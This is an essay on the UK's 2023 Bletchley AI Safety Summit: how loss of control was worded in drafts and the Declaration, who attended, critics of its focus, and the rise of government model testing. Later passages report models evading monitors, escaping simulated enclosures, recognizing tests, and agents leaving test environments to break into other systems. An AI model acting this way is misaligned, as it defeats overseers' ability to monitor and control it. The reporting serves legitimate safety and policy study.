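The officials' hedged wording was more balanced than their choice of sources. The chapter cites critics only twice, both times using the same article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wanted attention to go to the harm AI was already doing. Officials wrote that many experts thought the likelihood "very low", but they didn't cite any of those experts' reasons. Delegates who read the chapter would not have found the best skeptics' arguments, such as Hanson's comparison with ordinary principal–agent problems or Garfinkel's and Shah's technical objections.

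### What roundtable 3 concluded

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, led a discussion of loss of control on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* had framed the topic as "whether and how" very advanced AI could lead to a loss of control. According to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of roundtable summaries, participants considered the systems of the day relatively easy to control. Those systems needed human prompting, usually failed at plans with many steps, and could do little in the real world. Participants expected later models to improve in all three respects.

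The summary also says that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. It then repeats, almost word for word, Annex A's sentence about "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. Teo's group of ministers, executives and academics, one of eight that met that day, is unlikely to have arrived at the same sentence independently, so officials probably supplied it. The government said it had discussed the summaries with the chairs, so this one is better evidence of what officials and Teo were willing to publish than of who said what in the session.

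The next passage suggests that governments might need to act soon, by restricting some frontier development or "potentially even a pause", so that people could enjoy existing AI while researchers worked on safety. It also acknowledges the main difficulty, that a pause would depend on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from getting around it. Less than six weeks earlier, Dowden had told the United Nations that he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". The British government did not adopt the suggestion, and it published the summaries as chair of the summit, not as its own policy.

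Participants also thought that people should never hand certain decisions to an AI system, and that society needed to work out how to avoid relying on AI too much. They wanted rigorous tests in secure environments and more research on how a loss of control could come about. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official for digital technologies, told MPs that the Taskforce had presented early test results at the roundtables, including work on how far AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. He acknowledged that much of this work had not yet been peer reviewed.

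### From the draft to the Declaration

The Declaration that governments issued the same day is vaguer. Part of an earlier version survives because Bloomberg's reporters saw a draft dated 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable...* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes the draft's sentence on control. In it, the "most significant" safety risks came from intentional misuse or from "issues of control", in which AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Nine days later the same phrase about influence and control appeared in the government's paper. Very likely, the same officials wrote both texts or one set of drafters copied the other.

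*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, drops the phrase "loss of control". Governments agreed only that "substantial risks may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

| Text | AI systems seeking influence | People handing over control | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
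| Scope document, 25 September | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One of two areas of focus |
| Draft Declaration, 16 October | Yes | Not in the passages Bloomberg quoted | Among the "most significant" safety risks |
| Government paper, 25 October | Yes, as a contested possibility | Yes | Possibly catastrophic, but "hotly disputed" |
| Roundtable summary, 1 November | Systems might evade human control | Yes, as overreliance | Impossible to rule out; perhaps a reason for a pause |
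| Final Declaration, 1 November | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Substantial risks may arise" |

Negotiators downgraded loss of control from one of the most significant risks to a substantial one that "may" arise. They also removed the idea that an AI system could act against people, replacing a system that seeks influence with an "unintended issue of control", which could describe a fault in an autopilot. In exchange, the final text gained the word "alignment", which safety researchers use for the underlying technical problem, but few ministers would have understood it to mean an AI takeover. Governments kept a reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so the text still covered more than ordinary malfunctions.

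A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* observed that the declaration stopped short of "directly alluding to AI takeover". They found the wording slightly better than expected, though, and gave it "maybe B+".

It isn't known which government asked for the changes. Clifford refused to describe the negotiations when he appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. He named open models, how broadly to define safety, and the gap between countries that build AI and countries that only use it as subjects on which big questions remained, but not loss of control. The European Commission is unlikely to have objected, since Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the agreement to cover advanced systems that escape control. China is not an obvious objector either,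 because Clifford had found its researchers and officials keen to discuss such risks. Clifford did say that the Declaration had to stay "relatively high-level" to bring China and the United States together, and a sentence about machines seeking influence would have been easy to drop.

British ministers had softened their language a week earlier, when in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) Sunak placed losing control of AI among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. But the category remained in use after the Declaration. According to the UK government, Sunak's closing statement as chair listed loss of control among the harms that participants had found "particularly pressing". Afterward, in *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford still gave misuse and loss of control as the two biggest potential risks.

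### The charge of speculation and the evidence since 2023

Critics thought the category was too speculative to deserve so much of the world's attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported complaints about the choice of two risks. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the summit had moved long-term risks to the forefront. Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, made the most useful version of the criticism because he had been responsible for a comparable problem as head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

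In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin recalled that governments had once warned, in good faith, of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". They prepared for a catastrophe that never came and paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared the same mistake with AI. He accepted that somebody should monitor existential risk, but objected to how much of the limited effort available went to it. He also doubted that AI safety was a single thing, since protecting jobs, countering false information and controlling military systems require different work.

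The comparison is a good reason to be wary of official predictions, but it doesn't show whether this one is wrong. Clifford rejected the contrast between long-term and short-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. When he explained the most catastrophic risks to MPs, he also talked about people giving AI control over more and more of society and the economy, a process that had already begun. Martin's objection is much stronger against a takeover, for which there was almost no direct evidence in 2023.

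Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific assessment that could test such claims, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its organizers say that neither industry nor governments influenced its content. The first full edition, published in early 2025, described loss of control as a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It found that experts' views of the scenario ranged from implausible to likely, and that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to bring it about. The 2026 edition still found that systems lacked these abilities, but reported progress in relevant ones such as working autonomously. It also warned that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

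The European Union gave the category practical consequences in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is far clearer than anything in the summit's scope document. Britain had not written such rules for itself, but two people from the Taskforce's early months helped to write Europe's. Rajkumar was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

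The evidence on capability has changed most. Roundtable 3's participants had been reassured that AI systems failed at long plans, but by 2026 agents could finish software tasks that take a person hours. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 systems, concluded that AI was matching or passing human experts in a growing number of fields.

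People's ability to monitor these systems has also weakened. In May 2026 the institute published a study of how oversight could degrade as models improve, and in December *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that some of this was happening. Models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out the reasoning that many monitoring methods depend on. They could also better control what their written reasoning revealed when researchers asked them to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning. Because the models were following instructions, these results show that they can evade monitors, but not that they would do so unasked.

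Events outside such tests are more direct evidence of disposition. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of the two companies. The break-ins show that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to keep, which is a failure of control in the ordinary sense. They don't by themselves show that an agent sought lasting influence, because breaking through a barrier can be a way to finish an assigned task. But Bostrom's argument requires only that barriers stand between a machine and its goal, not that the machine desires power for its own sake.

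Very little of the new evidence concerns people handing control to AI. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a model evades a monitor, but they could not similarly test whether a bank or ministry that had relied on AI for years could still manage without it.

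## The Bletchley summit: participants, declaration and the complaint about present harms

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Only one of the eight discussions on the first day was about loss of control over AI. The summit produced a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union and a voluntary plan for testing new models. By then, more than a hundred unions, campaign groups and experts had complained that the organizers had invited the wrong people and chosen the wrong risks to discuss.

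### The two days

On the first morning, participants held roundtables on four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected jumps in AI's abilities, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. They then held four more on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired some of the roundtables, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the one on unexpected jumps. According to the UK government's summaries, his group saw benefits in open models but worried that nobody can withdraw one after its release, even if it proves dangerous.

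Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on society. Her group called current harms "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to enforce existing laws on privacy and liability, and to give ordinary citizens, including young people, a place on advisory boards.

Some groups went further than Rishi Sunak's government was willing to go. The session on developers, chaired by technology secretary Michelle Donelan, concluded that company safety policies were "just the baseline" and that governments still had to set standards and regulate. Six days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The scientists, led by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought companies selling AI should have to prove it was safe, and wanted off switches that nobody could remove.

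On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of leaders and company heads to discuss testing. Ministers held separate roundtables on international cooperation, where some worried about deepfakes in the many elections due in 2024. China had joined the first day's talks and agreed to the Declaration, but was not among the governments in the testing plan.

### Who was on the list

In early October Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, expected about 100 people, divided roughly evenly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. DIGIT quoted him saying this meant "very tough choices about invitations". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting.

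The UK government's list of participants, last updated on 31 October, named 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral organizations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 academic and civil society bodies. Half of the companies and industry bodies were based in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, seven worked mainly on catastrophic AI risk or had funded much of the work on it: GovAI, CLTR, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group. Another seven were better known for work on rights, discrimination and AI's effects on the public: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation, the Oxford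 Internet Institute and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Most of the other 32 were universities, academies and think tanks. This sorting is rough, and the first group had allies in other categories. For example, officials counted Apollo Research and Conjecture, which both worked on the dangers of advanced AI, as industry.

The participant list included no trade unions, and neither CSER nor FHI. Someone from FHI could have attended for the University of Oxford, which was listed, but the University of Cambridge was not. The law firm Allen & Overy reported in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that no regulators attended, although ministers had made existing regulators responsible for AI in Britain. The list is imperfect. Chile agreed to the Declaration without being on it, while New Zealand was on it but did not join the Declaration until October 2024.

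### What governments agreed in the Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, covers everyday uses of AI before frontier AI. The signatory governments observed that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

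The Bletchley Declaration expresses particular concern about the risks of the most advanced AI models in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. Its strongest warning is that these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This is its only use of "catastrophic". The words "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear, though British officials had discussed existential risk in their own papers the week before. Since most catastrophes are not existential, a government could agree to the text without accepting that AI might end or permanently cripple humanity.

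Governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. But they did no more than "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and they asked only for "context-appropriate" openness, so companies had no definite obligation that they could violate.

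The Declaration treated present and future harms differently mainly in what governments planned to do next. For frontier AI, they set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, developing policies in each country and supporting an international research network. The Declaration also mentioned nearly all of the campaigners' concerns about present harms, such as bias and privacy, but governments planned little new work on these and instead welcomed work already under way elsewhere.

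John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he hoped this was a tacit admission that the emphasis on existential risk had been too narrow. He also suggested that "safety" might just have been a word neutral enough for everyone to agree on. The second explanation seems more likely, because China, the United States, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia all had to accept the text.

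### Testing, a scientific report and more summits

Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed on the need to test new models before and after release for dangers to national security, public safety and society (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Governments planned to build their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances" and to share results where they safely could. Britain's contribution was AISI, which Sunak launched at the summit. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the details light and called the progress limited but meaningful.

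The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the group writing it, and participating countries would nominate a panel to advise the group. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the report to those of the United Nations' climate panel, though he thought it would have to come out faster. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute reported that representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations had contributed.

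South Korea agreed to host a smaller, virtual summit in six months, and France a full one in a year, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation were among the partners in an £80 million program to support AI for development, particularly in Africa.

Participants left their most ambitious ideas for later meetings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight subjects for those meetings. Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force. Some suggested presuming certain models dangerous until proven safe, or having governments test models early in training. Others wanted an infallible off switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure.

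### What the centers did and what they asked for

In the summer, GovAI held a small expert workshop, without government involvement, on what the summit should achieve. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim drew on the discussion to propose six kinds of outcome: shared statements by governments, the beginnings of new international institutions, publicity for British policies, commitments from AI companies, wider public understanding, and yearly summits. They published the proposals on 10 July, according to *On the UK Summit*, about eight weeks before the government announced its own objectives.

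Several people at the workshop also argued for inviting China. They expected the G7, the OECD and American-led meetings to exclude China, and thought it would accept global rules more readily if it had helped to write them. They thought export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay its ability to build dangerous models. One person disagreed, fearing that China would make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim added that inviting China might deter other participants and make some subjects harder to discuss.

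GovAI also worked with the government more directly. Its *Annual Report 2023* states that it wrote memos for British policymakers, seconded people to DSIT and gave remarks at the summit. GovAI described itself as "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute, though nonprofits often make such claims when they hope to attract funding. Still, because it lent staff to the ministry organizing the summit, it clearly had more access than an outsider.

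CLTR talked to teams across DSIT and ran workshops on foundation models with RAND Europe and the Office for AI. It wanted governments to move from voluntary promises to enforcement. CLTR's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* called for company commitments detailed enough for outsiders to check, compulsory reporting to governments, and a date for regulation, such as the end of 2024. CLTR worried that company heads and national leaders would dominate the summit, and wanted independent experts and civil society at the center of both the event and its preparation.

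Cambridge researchers contributed mostly from outside the summit. On 27 October, leading companies published their safety policies at the government's request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices the government had recommended that same day. Fifteen people took part in the review. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet.

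| Company | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

None of the six was ready to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case, or to let outsiders examine its training data. Meta lost most of its points on security and preventing misuse, which the reviewers linked to its policy of releasing models openly. All six met the practice of doing safety research, which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too loosely. The scores measure what companies had published more than how they behaved. Anthropic, for instance, lost points partly because it seemed to have misunderstood a question about training data. The exercise still gave journalists and officials a quick way to see how far the promises differed.

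The most radical proposals came from outside the Oxford and Cambridge centers. In *Taking control* (October 2023), Andrea Miotti wanted governments to ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT. The GovAI-led paper of July 2023 had suggested a threshold a hundred times higher, which would only trigger oversight. Under Miotti's plan, a single international body would do all research above the limit and could shut down dangerous AI in an emergency. Companies working on smaller but still risky systems would first have to show that those systems were safe. Miotti had ties to the campaign group Control AI and to Conjecture, which was on the summit's list.

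Miotti objected to policies under which companies promise more safeguards as their models become more capable. He argued that these policies count a model as safe until a test shows otherwise and let companies judge their own conduct, and that nobody yet knew what safeguards would control the most powerful systems. He would call the summit "adequate" only if everyone acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit further growth in AI systems.

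| Request | Who made it | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement on extreme risks | GovAI's workshop | Partly met, with "catastrophic" harm |
| China's participation | Several people at the workshop | In the Declaration, but not the testing plan |
| New international institutions | GovAI's workshop | A scientific report and cooperation on testing, but no new body |
| Further summits | GovAI's workshop | Agreed, in South Korea and France |
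| Detailed company commitments that outsiders can check | CLTR | Partly met by the published policies |
| Compulsory reporting to governments | CLTR | Not agreed |
| A date for regulation | CLTR | Not agreed |
| Acknowledgment of extinction risk | Miotti | Not in the Declaration |
| A limit on computing power | Miotti | Not agreed |
| Proof of safety before companies build risky systems | Miotti | A version for release discussed and put off |

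GovAI got the most of what it asked for, partly because governments do some of those things at almost any summit. Inviting China was a harder decision. Sunak made the choice that most of the workshop's argument favored, but there is no evidence that the argument persuaded him. CLTR had good access to officials but got very little of the enforcement it wanted. The result fell short of Miotti's standard, though that standard was almost impossible to meet. His limit would have stopped companies from training successors to products already on sale, and the governments at Bletchley met for only two days.

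### The complaint about present harms

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of most British trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signers included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

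They complained that the government had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and let a few large companies shape the rules. They also objected that the agenda focused on remote existential risks while people already faced "being fired from your job by algorithm". Their other examples included loan decisions based on a person's postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and large technology firms squeezing out artists and small businesses.

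The signatories named by Computer Weekly included two people who had spent years advising the government on AI before it took up frontier risk. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, had told the House of Lords in September that the Taskforce was overlooking existing expertise.

The complaint about exclusion was right about workers. The TUC's member unions represented 5.5 million people, yet the government gave places to 40 industry bodies and no union. The complaint was weaker as a claim about everyone who studied present harms, since groups working on those harms had about as many places as groups focused on catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed the letter and appeared on the official list. But they were research and advocacy organizations, and neither could speak for call center staff or benefit claimants as a union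 or claimants' group could.

Scholars at the Oxford Internet Institute, which was also on the list, focused on the agenda. Brent Mittelstadt, its director of research, argued that researchers had spent a decade developing ways to deal with the harms of existing AI, and that a summit about the frontier was "effectively" ignoring them. He asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate and warned them not to use frontier AI as an excuse. His colleague Ana Valdivia thought that the roundtable summaries strongly supported British regulation, and that it might soon come too late.

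Mittelstadt was right that the summit produced no new protection against biased or careless uses of AI, but it is less clear that the frontier agenda was to blame. Ministers had decided against new AI laws in the white paper of March 2023, before Downing Street turned to catastrophic risk, and they didn't legislate on frontier AI either. The frontier agenda mostly drew attention and staff time away from present harms. In the autumn of 2023, a great many of the ministers' speeches about AI were about models that did not yet exist.

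*After the Summit* (2023) called it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had encouraged the focus on long-term risks, since they had played down known risks before and tried to prevent regulation of them. But it also argued that no other forum seemed about to organize international work on long-term risks, and that this work would probably improve understanding of ordinary risks too. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise saw no need to set long-term and ordinary risks against each other. It wanted a definition of safety that covered the full range of harms, and pointed out that testing before release, accountability for companies and public involvement would help with most of them.

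### How the organizers and the centers replied

The UK government said it had heard these concerns before the summit. It reported 24 preparatory events with hundreds of participants, where people raised deepfakes, fraud, bias and job losses, and asked for social scientists and civil society to have a larger role in policy. Its named partners, none of them a union or a human rights group, were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution.

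A place at one of these events may have mattered more than the signers acknowledged, though it was not equivalent to a place at Bletchley. CLTR expected governments and companies to reach many of the important agreements before the summit, and they had in fact been exchanging drafts of the Declaration for weeks. Anyone outside both the negotiations and the summit therefore had very little influence on the text.

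After the summit, the government said that work on frontier AI should go alongside action on immediate harms. According to the chair's summary, participants wanted governments to tackle existing harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. They also welcomed work elsewhere, including a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. The government promised that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would study bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks.

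Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief, had warned against preparing only for spectacular disasters, but he firmly defended the summit. He said the alternative was "nothing at all", not "a better event". He still wanted a broader conversation that the large companies could not capture.

The centers' replies were closer to the critics' position than the open letter might suggest. On the first day of the summit, CSER published *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who had signed the pause letter that spring and now directed a Cambridge program on AI's future. He welcomed the agreement on catastrophic harm but said that attention to the frontier "must not detract from the crucial work" on bias, privacy and other harms to vulnerable people. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he rejected voluntary self-regulation and called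 for regulators able to intervene at each stage of a model's development. He also objected that most of the world had been absent, and did not want wealthy countries to do AI while everyone else "has AI done to them". At Bletchley, the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen also called for more voices from poorer countries, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

Before the unions published their letter, CLTR had asked for civil society to have a central role. Garfinkel and Heim of GovAI, by contrast, had written almost entirely about extreme risks and did not include bias, surveillance or working conditions among their suggested subjects. After the summit, they and four colleagues judged it "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*.

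### From Seoul to Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, it kept safety as its main subject and built on the promises companies had made at Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and others joined later. The commitments partly met CLTR's call for more detailed promises, but they were still voluntary. McDermid (2024), the York safety engineer who had reviewed the government's 2023 risk paper, discussed an outside review later that year in which no company scored higher than a C for its safety practices, a result he didn't find surprising.

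France changed the agenda at the third summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. A month earlier, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* on GovAI's blog, Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues had hoped for continued progress on the companies' safety commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that dozens of governments and companies instead promised open, sustainable AI in the "public interest". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the think tank RUSI, called this a pivot "to boosterism". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found that researchers were still making progress on risk at side events, while politicians in the main hall had lost interest.

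The open letter's signers had also wanted a broader agenda than frontier risk, and some of the language at the Paris summit resembled theirs. But people who attended told Computer Weekly that there was worryingly little to stop a few companies from gaining still more power over AI, a danger the signers had described in 2023. India kept the broader approach when it hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

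## Testing models for dangerous capabilities, from research proposal to the AI Security Institute

After 2024 the international summits focused less on AI safety, but the testing program that Sunak launched at Bletchley kept growing. Its basic idea is that someone other than the developer should find out what a new model can do before the public gets it. In May 2023, researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits described how this could work. That same month, three company heads discussed the dangers of AI with Sunak in Downing Street.

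### The proposal of May 2023

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, pointed out that researchers already tested models for bias, falsehoods and toxic language, but very rarely for the ability to cause a disaster. By an extreme risk they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable upheaval in politics and society. They proposed two kinds of test:

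- **Dangerous-capability evaluations** measure what a model is able to do. The paper lists nine abilities to look for: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, political strategy, obtaining weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself.
- **Alignment evaluations** measure what a model tends to do with its abilities. Testers would check, for example, whether it seeks power, resists being switched off or pursues goals that nobody gave it.

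They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. Bad results on capability tests alone would therefore oblige a developer to have very strong controls against misuse, and very strong evidence of alignment, before releasing the model.

Shevlane and colleagues expected such evidence to be the hardest part. A chatbot may say that it doesn't mind being shut down, but this reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

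In their plan, a developer starts before the new model exists, testing smaller or older models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It then repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results are alarming, it delays or pauses the training, looks for the cause, and changes its methods or settles for a weaker model. Before release, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors test the finished model, and their results determine whether the company releases it and with what restrictions. Testing continues after release because people find new uses for the model and companies update their products. Even a model used only by the company's own programmers might need testing before they start using it.

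The paper also suggested that governments require outside audits, set a minimum period for testing before release, and make clear that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks. In a mature system, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run.

Shevlane and colleagues described several limits of testing. Testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of, or foresee every way a model will interact with the world. They may also fail to draw out an ability that a model already has, such as step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. A model that recognizes a test could behave well on purpose. Developers could also train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues also listed too much trust in test results as a risk.

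Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind. Three worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centers, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung at GovAI and Shahar Avin at CSER. Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung had by then left GovAI, Dafoe for Google DeepMind and Leung for OpenAI.

Five of the authors later worked with the Taskforce or AISI, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as advisers, and Leung, Avin and Divya Siddarth as staff or on secondment. Christiano and Siddarth also had ties to the Taskforce's partner organizations. Leung had helped organize a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, eight months before she joined the government. These ties connect a research paper to the people who put it into practice more closely than anything in the October risk papers does. But companies had already begun such testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had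 let ARC Evals examine GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

### ARC Evals' study of autonomous agents

ARC Evals published a fuller study in August 2023, shortly before Hogarth named the organization as one of the Taskforce's first partners. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) examined how close AI systems were to surviving on the internet by themselves. Such a system could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed. The researchers thought this would make the damage much harder to limit, since thousands or millions of copies might run for years.

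A language model by itself only produces text. The researchers turned models into agents by connecting them to a program that carried out the actions they wrote, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program then returned the result to the model, which chose its next action. The team built four agents this way, three from GPT-4 and one from Claude, and had each attempt the same 12 tasks once. Human overseers intercepted any emails to real people. They also overrode the models' refusals to do unethical tasks, because the aim was to measure what the agents could do.

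| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in the computer's files | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 of 4, and two in part |
| Set up an open AI model on a rented server | None, but one in part |
| Seven others, including creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting dogs in a picture and tricking a student into giving up a password | None |

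The agents completed nine of 48 attempts and partly completed three more. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't recover when something went wrong. In the password-stealing task, the target was a student who had agreed to take part, but one agent researched a different person with the same name. It then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. Another agent had to make the program running it restart after every crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine.

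Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they considered easier than surviving online, so they could reasonably conclude that these agents were far from able to do that. They were much less confident about the next generation. They had built the agents with moderate effort and without retraining the models, and a better-designed agent might have done more with the same model. They also found that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI had adjusted it to be more helpful and less harmful. Ordinary product training may therefore sometimes increase abilities that worry testers.

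The researchers called their work a pilot for the kind of testing that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. It covered only a small part of the proposal, since it measured abilities and not alignment. It was useful to the Taskforce mainly as a working example of how to test an agent on whole tasks rather than exam questions. The government cited ARC Evals' findings in its October paper on AI risk.

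### Getting access to the models

The Taskforce could do similar work on unreleased models only if their owners cooperated. When Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, he left the details open. According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, researchers can study a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

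The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would make the same demand. Officials soon realized they could run their planned tests by typing questions to a model, so they dropped the request. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. TIME reports that they thought staying on good terms with the companies was far more important than pressing them and risking the loss of all access.

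Testing a model on the company's own computers also meant that the company might watch. Some researchers worried that a developer could learn what the tests were and adjust its model to hide unsafe behavior. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that required similar skills.

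This bargain was workable, but it gave up some of the advantage of having a government do the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because this required very sensitive knowledge. Under the compromise, officials could use that knowledge to design questions and judge answers but couldn't put it to the model directly. They also had to rely on the companies to keep their promise about logs.

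### The AI Safety Institute and its first tests

Sunak turned the Taskforce into AISI on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", people losing control of AI completely. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis welcomed it. TIME put the institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

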